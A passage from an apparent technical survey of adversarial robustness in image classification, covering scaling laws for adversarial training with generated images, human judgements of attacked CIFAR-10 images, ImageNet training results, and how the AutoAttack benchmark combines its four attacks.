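| Twice the parameters | 0.054 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 0.724 | 71.5% |
| Twice the images | 0.064 | 0.093 | 0.561 | 0.717 | 72.0% |
| Perfect images (FID 0) | 0.064 | 0.143 | 0.480 | 0.686 | 74.3% |
| Unlimited parameters and images, FID 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
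| Unlimited parameters and images, FID 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

This network would gain more from perfect images than from doubling both its size and its training set. Over three quarters of its loss is the floor, which neither doubling affects.

Bartoldson and colleagues left two of the seven sources, PFGM++ and EDM with six steps, out of the fit, and the law still accurately predicted the losses of networks trained on them. It did poorly when they tried to include the worst images, from EDM with five steps. They therefore fitted a second, more complicated law that covered all seven sources, in which poor images limit the benefit of a larger training set.

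### Dividing compute between network and images

For these networks, a training run takes about 7,822 · N · D FLOPs, compared with the rule of 6 · N · D for language models. The factor is much larger because a convolutional network applies each parameter at many positions in the image, and each step of adversarial training takes as much compute as 27 forward passes. With a fixed compute budget, doubling the network's size requires halving the number of images.

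The best way to divide compute between a larger network and more training images depends on image quality, because poor images are less worth adding. Bartoldson and colleagues identified the combination of network and training set that gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. With the worst images, the best network size grew as FLOPs^0.73 and the best number of images as FLOPs^0.27. With ten times the compute, the network should therefore be 5.4 times as large and the training set 1.9 times as large. With PFGM++ images, the exponents were 0.56 and 0.43, so the network should be 3.6 times as large and the training set 2.7 times as large. The formula with quality terms gives exponents of 0.48 and 0.52 for good images, so the evidence supports a roughly equal split for them but not an exact ratio.

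By any of these estimates, Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 was too large for its compute budget and had seen too few images. With the same budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters, less than a third as many, and it reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the WRN-70-16. The two networks also differed in their training data, since the new one used images from three generators instead of one. Bartoldson and colleagues also calculated that a network half the best size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss. This can be worthwhile because a smaller network takes less compute to run.

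They then trained a much larger network, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters. It processed 500 million generated images, 300 million of them distinct, with one original CIFAR-10 image mixed in for every seven generated ones. The run took over 10²¹ FLOPs, and the network reached 73.71% robust accuracy on RobustBench and 93.68% clean accuracy. For a network of this size and 500 million DG images, the formula predicts 73.7% under the PGD attack, or about 72.7% under AutoAttack. The prediction is good for a run almost six times as large as any used to fit the formula, especially since the formula does not account for the original images.

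### The plateau and the price of reaching it

The bottom row of the table shows the predicted ceiling. With perfect images, unlimited data and a network of unlimited size, robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. With the best images available to Bartoldson and colleagues, it would level off at about 84%.

Progress towards the ceiling would be extremely slow. With compute allocated optimally, the first two terms together shrink in proportion to FLOPs^(−0.117), so each halving of the remaining distance to the plateau takes about 370 times as much compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with perfect images, equivalent to running 25,000 GPUs of the kind current in 2024 for about 3,000 years.

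The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs is very sensitive to the exact target. The published constants put the plateau at 89.8%, so the law never reaches the study's average human accuracy of 90.46%. At 10³⁰ FLOPs it gives 88.7%. A target one point lower would reduce the estimate by a factor of several hundred, and a target half a point higher would raise it by about as much. The estimate still shows that scaling alone will not bring the 2024 recipe to human accuracy, since even a millionth of that compute would be far more than anyone spends on CIFAR-10.

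The plateau depends on three extrapolations. The first is in compute. The largest run in the fit used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly four billion times less than 10³⁰. The second is in image quality. No source had an FID below 1.65, so the rise in the ceiling from 84% to 90% comes entirely from the assumed form (1 + FID)^ε. An FID of zero is also an odd definition of perfect images, since FID does not penalize copying. The third extends a linear fit between loss and accuracy. The networks used in that fit had losses of about 0.73 or more, and the relationship may not stay linear down to 0.48.

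The predicted ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. The more complicated formula has a floor of 0.52 with perfect images, which the same line converts to a robust accuracy of about 87%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted both formulas only to wide residual networks. Wu and colleagues later trained a vision transformer, ViT-L/2, that reached 74.97% with fewer parameters than the WRN-94-16 and only 50 million distinct images. This suggests that the constants, and perhaps the floor, depend on the type of network, although one result does not refute a plateau.

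The estimate also counts only training compute. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports large gains in robustness from using more compute at inference, if training has prepared the model to use it. Most of its tests were on smaller vision-language models, so it does not show whether this would raise the CIFAR-10 ceiling.

### What people see in the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues wondered whether the floor came from a flaw in their formula or from the benchmark itself. The standard budget rests on the assumption that no allowed change alters what a picture shows. If some allowed changes do, no sensible classifier can score 100%.

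To check, they took the 2,629 test images that their record network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of every image with one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the clean versions, working on a web page in batches of 100, at home or in the office, with no time limit. GPT-4 labelled the attacked images too.

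People's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Bartoldson and colleagues then assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network had got right under attack. On that assumption, average human accuracy on the full attacked test set was 90.46%, and GPT-4's was 85.31%.

They called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, which they called deceptive, most participants saw the same wrong class as the network. One test image of a horse, for example, looked like a dog after the attack. The rest were ambiguous and showed no clear object of the right class. Removing all 727 from the test set raised the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human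 average to 96.46%.

The claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from the average human error of 9.54%. The validity rule gives a lower share, 727 images or 7.3% of the test set. Some of the human errors are also unrelated to the attack. The network had misclassified 632 of the 2,629 selected images before the attack, so many were hard from the start. If the 25% drop means percentage points, people also mislabelled 11% of the clean versions, which would account for nearly a third of their errors. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) cites a relabelling of CIFAR-10 in which people gave uncertain labels to over a third of the unattacked images.

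Three labellers from one team are too few for a precise figure, and the team had a reason to expect invalid images. More fundamentally, the images were made to attack a single network. A fragile network can be fooled by changes that people cannot interpret, but fooling a robust one requires altering features that people also use. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), who found that images made by attacking a robust network fool people more easily. The share of invalid images therefore depends on the network and the attack, and it may grow as networks improve.

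The human error rate under attack could already be higher than the 90.46% accuracy figure implies. The attacks were not designed to fool the human participants, so there may be allowed changes that would mislead a person on some of the 7,371 images the team did not check. Bartoldson and colleagues say that 90.46% does not measure how people would do if they were the target.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, gives a second, informal sign of invalid images. He showed a lecture audience two images altered by attacks within 8/255 and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. Most chose "road" for an image that had originally shown a house, and "mountain" for one that had shown the sea. But he picked both examples himself from attacks on his own defence, which looks better if people make the same mistakes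 it does.

Invalid images are a problem for training as well as testing. The weaker ten-step attack used in training turned the same horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the network was still trained to label it a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues propose filtering such images out of both training and benchmarks, and designing attacks that produce only valid images. Excluding a fixed list of 727 images would not solve the problem for long, because an attack on another network would make different images invalid.

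### Whether 90% is a real limit

The human average and the predicted plateau are both close to 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat each as support for the other. The link is plausible because a network that has learned what horses and dogs look like should answer "dog" when an attack has made a horse look like a dog, and that answer is scored as an error. But the agreement is loose. Different versions of the law predict a plateau between 87% and 90%, while the human limit is 90.5% or 92.7%, depending on how human errors are counted.

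It is still mathematically possible to classify an invalid image correctly. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the l-infinity distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes. The smallest distance was 0.212 between two training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image. An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can therefore move an image only a small part of the way to any image of another class.

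Yang and colleagues proved that whenever classes lie at least 2ε apart, where ε is the most an attack can change an image, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Their proof uses a classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest possible image. Suppose ε is 0.031 and images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart. An attacked horse image is then at most 0.031 from its original and, by the triangle inequality, at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from every image of another class. The classifier therefore still answers "horse", even if the attacked image looks like a dog to people.

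This classifier requires every image that could belong to each class, but the training set has only 50,000 examples. Yang and colleagues measured distances only within the dataset, although they argue that very close pairs must be rare among all possible photographs if none appears in the test set. The l-infinity distance is also a poor measure of how different two images look, because changing one pixel value by 0.2 is enough to put them 0.2 apart. An attacked image of a horse can look like a dog and still be far from every dog image in CIFAR-10. A score above 90% is therefore possible in principle, but the network would have to give the original label to some images in which people see something else.

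Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue for a much lower limit based on the Bayes error, the smallest error any classifier can have when the classes overlap. They spread each class's distribution over the attacker's budget, which increases the overlap, and estimate the resulting Bayes error. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, they conclude that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy.

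That bound is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The WRN-94-16 reached 73.71% at 8/255, where the attacker can make every change allowed at 2/255 and more. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the measured figure is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, but for both to be correct, AutoAttack would have to be missing adversarial examples on more than 6% of the test images. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured also show no overlap between classes at this budget. It seems more likely that the bound is wrong because of an error in estimating the distribution of images from a limited sample.

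### Errors that people do not share

Invalid images account for only 727 of the record network's 2,629 errors. Participants could still identify the object in the other 1,902, so most of the network's gap to a perfect score is its own failure. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for why such failures persist.

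They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with over 90% confidence. To sample from it, they start with random noise and change the pixels step by step to raise the network's confidence, until it passes 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

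Each λ is the variance in one direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, d is 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, d is 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation is in one direction.

Real CIFAR-10 images of one class have a participation ratio, a measure of dimension, of about 10. The images that an ordinary, non-robust WRN-28-10 confidently assigns to one class have a participation ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment because volume grows exponentially with dimension. The network confidently classifies an enormous number of images as cats that look like noise to people. If the "cat" region nearly fills the space of images, every picture of a dog is close to it, and a small change is enough to move the picture into that region.

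In a toy model, they replaced the region with an ellipsoid of dimension d in a space of dimension D. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. This illustrates the idea but does not explain attacks at the standard budget. Moving every pixel value by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only about 3.

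The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them adversarially trained, including several that used generated images. More robust networks tended to have lower participation ratios, but even the most robust had ratios of about 250, and their samples usually still looked like noise. But in the redesigned WRN-70-16 of Peng and colleagues, the classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140, produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer. Salvatore and colleagues found a similar relationship on ImageNet.

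They conclude that a network cannot become fully robust until these dimensions come down to human levels. The correlation does not establish that, partly because of how they sample. The starting noise varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples are still nearly the same noise, so the participation ratio will be high. A robust network requires larger changes, which give the samples more of a common pattern and lower the ratio. The ratio may therefore partly measure robustness rather than cause it. Comparing robust networks with real photographs is also awkward, because these networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about test images they classify correctly. Most real photographs would fall outside the set defined by the 90% threshold.

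One test of the explanation would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional regions and see whether robust accuracy rises by more than adversarial training alone can achieve. The paper proposes this but does not try it. It also gives no number for a ceiling, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 90% estimate.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four robust ImageNet classifiers with people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers disagreed. For example, one classifier called a picture a lion and the other called it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

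Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%, while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. On every picture, exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with any given person, so the average over the four has to be 50%. Their similar scores show that none of the four is clearly closer to people than the others. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap cannot be converted into robust accuracy on the usual benchmarks, because these are unusual images built to provoke disagreement rather than photographs with small changes.

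## Extra data on ImageNet

ImageNet has about 25 times as many training photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 times as many classes, so each class has only about 1,300 photographs, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. The photographs are also larger and more varied, and networks usually see them at 224 by 224 pixels. It isn't obvious from these numbers whether robust training on ImageNet is short of data. The usual l-infinity budget is 4/255, half that used for CIFAR-10.

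### Generated images

Gowal and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet with five million images from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The gain was under one point, whereas a million generated images had improved a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 by 6.3 points. Huang and colleagues later got much larger gains with four million images from LightningDiT, a newer diffusion model.

| Network | Starting weights | Epochs | Robust accuracy without generated images | With generated images | Gain |
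|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random | 200 | 42.57% | 42.75% | 0.18 |
| ResNet-152 | Random | 100 | 40.04% | 42.31% | 2.27 |
| ResNet-152 | Random | 200 | 44.44% | 45.30% | 0.86 |
| ConvNeXt-B | DINOv3 | 100 | 49.40% | 54.34% | 4.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | DINOv3 | 100 | 51.62% | 54.88% | 3.26 |

The first three rows come from Gowal and colleagues, and the last two from Huang and colleagues. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer that divides images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

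In the ResNet-152 runs, training length mattered more than extra images. Doubling the run from 100 to 200 epochs on the original photographs alone raised robust accuracy by 4.4 points, five times the gain from generated images at 200 epochs. On CIFAR-10, doubling a run without new images had lowered robust accuracy. The ResNet-152 could evidently still learn more from its 1.3 million photographs, which left less for generated images to add. Rice and colleagues did find severe robust overfitting on ImageNet, but with a different learning-rate schedule.

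Gowal and colleagues also made limited use of the generated images. The five million images were only about four times the size of the original set, whereas a million images is 20 times the size of CIFAR-10's, and original photographs still made up 80% of each batch. They attributed the ResNet-50's negligible gain to its small size, in line with their theory. Their attacks targeted only the ten most likely wrong classes for each image, so the reported robust accuracies may be slightly high, but this applies equally to the networks trained with and without generated images.

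The gains Huang and colleagues found are too large to be due to chance. They trained each network three times, and the standard deviations were below half a point. Clean accuracy also rose, by 2.5 points for ConvNeXt-B and 0.9 for ViT-B/16. However, robustness to another kind of attack did not always improve. Against l2 attacks with a budget of 2, ConvNeXt-B's accuracy rose from 40.0% to 43.5%, but ViT-B/16's fell from 53.3% to 50.8%.

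### What the two experiments can show together

Huang and colleagues trained one network with generated images and a baseline without them. Both started from DINOv3, a model pretrained without labels on a huge collection of outside photographs, so pretraining does not explain the difference between them. But this means the baseline also used data from outside ImageNet, and the experiment does not show how much generated images would help a network that starts from random weights.

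Pretraining also has a large effect. A ViT-B/16 that Huang and colleagues trained from scratch reached 48.06%, compared with 54.88% for the pretrained network that used generated images. They list the two results side by side, so the network trained from scratch probably used generated images too. If so, pretraining added 6.8 points, about twice as much as the generated images did. If it used only original photographs, it should be compared with the pretrained network that did the same, which reached 51.62%, and pretraining added 3.6 points.

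Training length is less likely to explain the gains. Huang and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks for 100 epochs but did not say whether an epoch includes the generated images. Their reported computing time suggests that it does not. An ImageNet epoch took about 20 minutes on four graphics cards, so 100 epochs took about 133 GPU hours. If epochs had included the generated images, networks trained with them would have had about four times as many training steps as those trained without. The twelve such runs in the main ImageNet comparison would then have needed about 6,500 GPU hours, but the whole paper, including CIFAR, used about 6,000.

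Generated images can therefore improve robust accuracy on ImageNet by three to five points, at least for pretrained networks. Gowal and colleagues gained much less, and the reason is unclear. The newer generator could explain the gap, because replacing DDPM with EDM made a big difference on CIFAR-10, but neither experiment compared two generators on ImageNet. The experiments also differ in network, starting weights, loss and possibly the share of generated images in each batch.

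### Starting from an ordinary trained network

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, got gains of similar size without any new images. They started with a network trained normally on the same 1.3 million photographs, then trained it adversarially. The starting network has no robustness, but its already low loss on clean images helps in the difficult first stage of adversarial training.

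They added this starting point, heavy augmentation and longer training one after another. The augmentation included CutMix, *mixup* and randomly chosen distortions. They also tried replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a few overlapping convolutions called a convolutional stem. The table shows robust accuracy after each change.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T with stem | ViT-S | ViT-S with stem |
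|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from a trained network | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Add heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| Train for 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Starting from pretrained weights alone added between 4.5 and 9.9 points. It also made heavy augmentation possible, since a ConvNeXt trained with heavy augmentation from random weights failed completely. Augmentation then added about five points to the ConvNeXt networks, as much as Huang and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B gained from four million generated images. On CIFAR-10, CutMix partly substituted for extra data, and heavy augmentation may do the same on ImageNet. These experiments don't show whether generated images would still add three to five points to Singh and colleagues' full recipe.

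The convolutional stem made little difference to ConvNeXt-T's l-infinity robustness, but with the basic recipe it raised accuracy under an l2 budget of 2 from 28.9% to 40.2%. None of these networks was trained against l2 attacks.

Singh and colleagues also tried starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of about 14 million photographs, but this gave no further benefit. Much of the advantage of starting from a pretrained network therefore seems to come from easier training rather than from information in extra photographs. This may also apply to DINOv3, although it was trained on far more images and in a different way.

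With the full recipe, a ConvNeXt-T with 28.6 million parameters reached 50.2% under AutoAttack, and the best large network reached 56.3%. These were 5.8 and 2.8 points above the previous records. The 56.3% is higher than the 54.88% that Huang and colleagues got with DINOv3 and four million generated images, and about equal to the 56.42% they got by adding feature alignment. Singh and colleagues tested on the 5,000 validation images that RobustBench uses. An accuracy near 50% on that many images has a standard error of 0.7 points, so a one-point difference between separately published networks deserves little weight.

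### Adversarial training on web images

Singh and colleagues deliberately kept to the original training set. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) added DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.4 billion web images, to ImageNet. Their framework, AdvXL, produced a ViT-g/14 with about a billion parameters that beat the previous l-infinity record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points. The gains were 14.2 points under l2 attacks and 12.9 points under l1 attacks.

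Adversarial training on this scale is feasible because nearly all of it used very small images. According to the training schedule that Wang, Li and colleagues published with their code, the network processed 5.12 billion images at 84 by 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 by 224 and 6.4 million at 336 by 336. The attacks took only two or three steps. A ViT-g/14 cuts images into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so an 84 by 84 image has 36 patches and a 224 by 224 image has 256. Each small image therefore takes about a seventh of the computation of a 224 by 224 one, but the small images account for over 90% of all the patches processed. Even so, the network processed about 40 times as many images as it would in a 100-epoch run on ImageNet.

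Wang, Li and colleagues report that the resulting network has 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy, with 70.4% under l2 attacks and 46.7% under l1. A somewhat smaller ViT-H/14 trained on the same schedule reached 69.8% robust accuracy. This is the largest improvement from real extra data on any of the main benchmarks, but the data doesn't explain all of it, because the network was also much larger than earlier robust ones and trained for far longer. Resolution may also have helped, since AdvXL's training ended at 336 pixels while RobustBench tests at 224. Singh and colleagues found that testing at a higher resolution raised robust accuracy, even though it gives the attacker more pixels to change.

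An 11.4-point gain implies that the previous record was about 59.6%. This matches the 59.56% that RobustBench lists for a Swin-L, a transformer with nearly 200 million parameters. The model comes from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which introduced ARES-Bench. This benchmark tests networks on both attacks and natural changes in the images, because most earlier benchmarks rarely covered both.

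Singh and colleagues' networks are also on RobustBench, but AdvXL's are missing. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 30 robust ImageNet networks on RobustBench with that of the best ordinary network, which was 91.0%. The smallest gap was 9.52 points, so no listed network had clean accuracy above 81.5%, whereas both of AdvXL's networks have 83.9%. The listed networks averaged 73.1% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy. The best reported results on ImageNet are therefore much higher than those at the top of this ranking.

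Training with generated images may now work as well as training with web photographs. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, report 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, half a point above AdvXL. The loss oscillated during training, which led to overfitting on attacked images, and they developed ways to reduce it. They credit both synthetic data and larger models, so the images alone may not be as useful as 1.4 billion photographs. Still, the result shows that training with generated images can achieve more on ImageNet than the small gains of 2021. Bunzel's most recent RobustBench entries date from 2024, so this result was not in that ranking either.

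### More data without adversarial training

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) examined whether training on more images makes a network more robust even without adversarial training. It tested 36 vision models, none of them adversarially trained, with training sets ranging from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The models included ordinary classifiers, CLIP models trained on images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels.

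The attacks were also much weaker than AutoAttack in one important way, because they did not use the model's gradients to search for its mistakes. They fell into six groups:

- random changes to colour, contrast or brightness
- two kinds of semi-transparent geometric masks, similar to those in CAPTCHA puzzles
- manipulations with objects from COCO, another image dataset
- ImageNet-C, a set of common corruptions
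- ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes

There was no limit on the size of a change, so many of them are obvious to people. Zimmerli and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. Averaged over the six groups, it followed

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

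Each tenfold increase in data thus lowers the rate by about three points. The formula gives 36% for a model trained on 1.2 million images and 23% for one trained on 22 billion.

Most of this trend disappears after accounting for model size, since larger models usually train on more data (the correlation was 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, ten times the data lowered the attack success rate by only 0.46 points, while a model ten times as large lowered it by 12.5. By this estimate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower the rate by about two points. The exact split between the two effects is uncertain because there were only 36 models, which also differed in architecture and training method.

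Zimmerli and colleagues concluded that data quality matters more than quantity. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close. DINOv2-G is one of the largest models in the study, with 1.14 billion parameters, but DINOv2-L did almost as well at about a quarter of the size. Most CLIP models did worse than the trend predicts for such huge training sets, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of web data.

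That explanation is plausible, but it can't be separated from the others because DINOv2 and CLIP differ in training method as well as training data. Dataset size still mattered within CLIP, where models trained on larger datasets were almost always more robust than models with the same architecture trained on smaller ones.

These results provide little evidence about robust accuracy as RobustBench measures it. A model can classify masked and colour-shifted images well and still fail on nearly every image under a gradient-based attack. Carmon and colleagues' normally trained network failed this way on CIFAR-10. Zimmerli and colleagues propose gradient-based attacks as the next test of their trend.

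## How AutoAttack measures robust accuracy

Until 2020, people who proposed a defence usually chose the attack that tested it, along with its step size, number of steps and number of random restarts. Most chose PGD or something weaker, such as FGSM. A badly tuned attack fails more often and makes the defence look better, and readers can't tell this from the published accuracy. Guidelines for testing defences already existed, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could get the evaluation wrong. They created AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every network, so the tester supplies only the network, the images and the perturbation budget.

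### APGD and its step-size rule

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD). Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Croce and Hein found that its loss levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and that such small steps don't give better results either. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

APGD starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, and makes them smaller when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

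- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After halving the step size, APGD restarts from the best point it has found. At a budget of 8/255, for example, the first steps have size 16/255, and at least 17 of the first 22 must raise the loss, or APGD halves the step size. If it does so at each of the first four checkpoints, the step size is 1/255 after step 70. The checkpoints get closer together because the early steps explore the whole allowed region and the later ones refine the best point. APGD also adds momentum, combining 75% of each new step with 25% of the previous move.

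Croce and Hein compared APGD with six variants of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks, giving every attack the same number of steps. With the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the best single variant. The improvement is small, but the best step size for PGD varied between networks, and APGD removes the need to search for it. PGD did better mainly on networks with masked gradients, where huge fixed steps work like a random search.

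### A loss that ignores the scale of the outputs

The loss made a bigger difference than the step size. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for each class i and converts the logits into probabilities pᵢ. For an image whose correct class is y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

where the sum covers all the wrong classes. If the network is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. The computer may then round it to exactly zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing a single prediction. On one CIFAR-10 network with very large logits, APGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. APGD with a different loss lowered it to 41.16%.

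That other loss is the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = − (z_y − max zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

The maximum is over the wrong classes, and π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the right class's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. The attack changes the image to raise the DLR, which is positive only when the network misclassifies it.

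Multiplying every logit by a positive constant doesn't change the DLR, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same amount. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it either, because the constant cancels in each difference. Suppose the logits are 10, 7, 4 and 1, and the correct class has the logit of 10. The DLR is −3/6 = −0.5, and the correct class has a probability of 95%. If we multiply all the logits by 100, the DLR is −300/600, which is still −0.5. But the runner-up's probability falls to about e⁻³⁰⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero.

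The older C&W loss, max zᵢ − z_y, also uses logits instead of probabilities, but its size still depends on their scale. On the same 43 networks, average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with C&W and 48.53% with DLR. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average by 5.5 points, over six times as much as the step-size rule did.

AutoAttack uses APGD once with cross-entropy and once with a targeted form of DLR, which aims at one particular wrong class t:

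targeted DLR = − (z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2)

The denominator has to change because, when t is the third-ranked class, the old one would equal the numerator for any correctly classified image. The loss would then be stuck at −1 and have no gradient. AutoAttack runs the targeted attack on the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. On CIFAR and ImageNet networks, the targeted form was stronger than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons. It lowered one network's robust accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9%.

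### FAB and Square

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that makes the network choose a wrong class, and it succeeds if that change fits within the budget. At each step it treats the difference between the right and wrong logits as a linear function, moves towards the point where that function is zero, and pulls the result back towards the original image. For a linear classifier, a single calculation gives this smallest change. The three-input classifier from earlier had a margin of 0.10 and absolute weights adding up to 3.5, so the smallest l-infinity change that reaches its boundary is 0.10/3.5 = 0.029, just inside the budget of 0.0314.

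A deep network's boundary is curved, so FAB repeats this for 100 steps. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every class at every step, which takes too much time and memory with 100 or 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version, again with nine wrong classes.

The last attack, introduced in *Square Attack* by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, uses only the network's output scores and needs no gradients. It picks a square at a random position in the image and moves the values inside it to the edge of the budget. It keeps the change only if this brings the network closer to a mistake, then tries another square. The squares cover most of the image at first and shrink over time. AutoAttack allows 5,000 tries per image. Gradient masking doesn't affect the search, but on most CIFAR-10 networks the attack finds fewer adversarial examples than the gradient attacks do.

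### Combining the four attacks

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack runs them in a fixed order and drops an image as soon as one succeeds. The following example uses invented numbers for a test set of 10,000 images.

| Stage | Images tested | Newly misclassified | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10,000 | 700 | 9,300 |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 9,300 | 2,000 | 7,300 |
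| APGD with targeted DLR | 7,300 | 280 | 7,020 |
| Targeted FAB | 7,020 | 2 | 7,018 |
| Square | 7,018 | 0 | 7,018 |

Clean accuracy is 93.00% and robust accuracy is 70.18%. On its own, FAB might have fooled the network on more than 2,000 images, but it had only two successes here because APGD had already removed nearly all of those images. The order of the attacks affects the running time much more than the result. Only the images that survive APGD go through the slower FAB and Square attacks, so a more robust network takes longer to test.

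Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately on the full test set. The table shows the results for five of the CIFAR-10 networks they tested, with a budget of 8/255 or 0.031.

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
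| Control of level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

For robust self-training and TRADES, the targeted APGD attack accounts for almost the whole result. In the TRADES row, APGD with cross-entropy contributed about 1.2 points of the 3.35-point drop from the 1,000-step PGD figure, the targeted DLR loss another 2.2, and FAB and Square together only 0.02.

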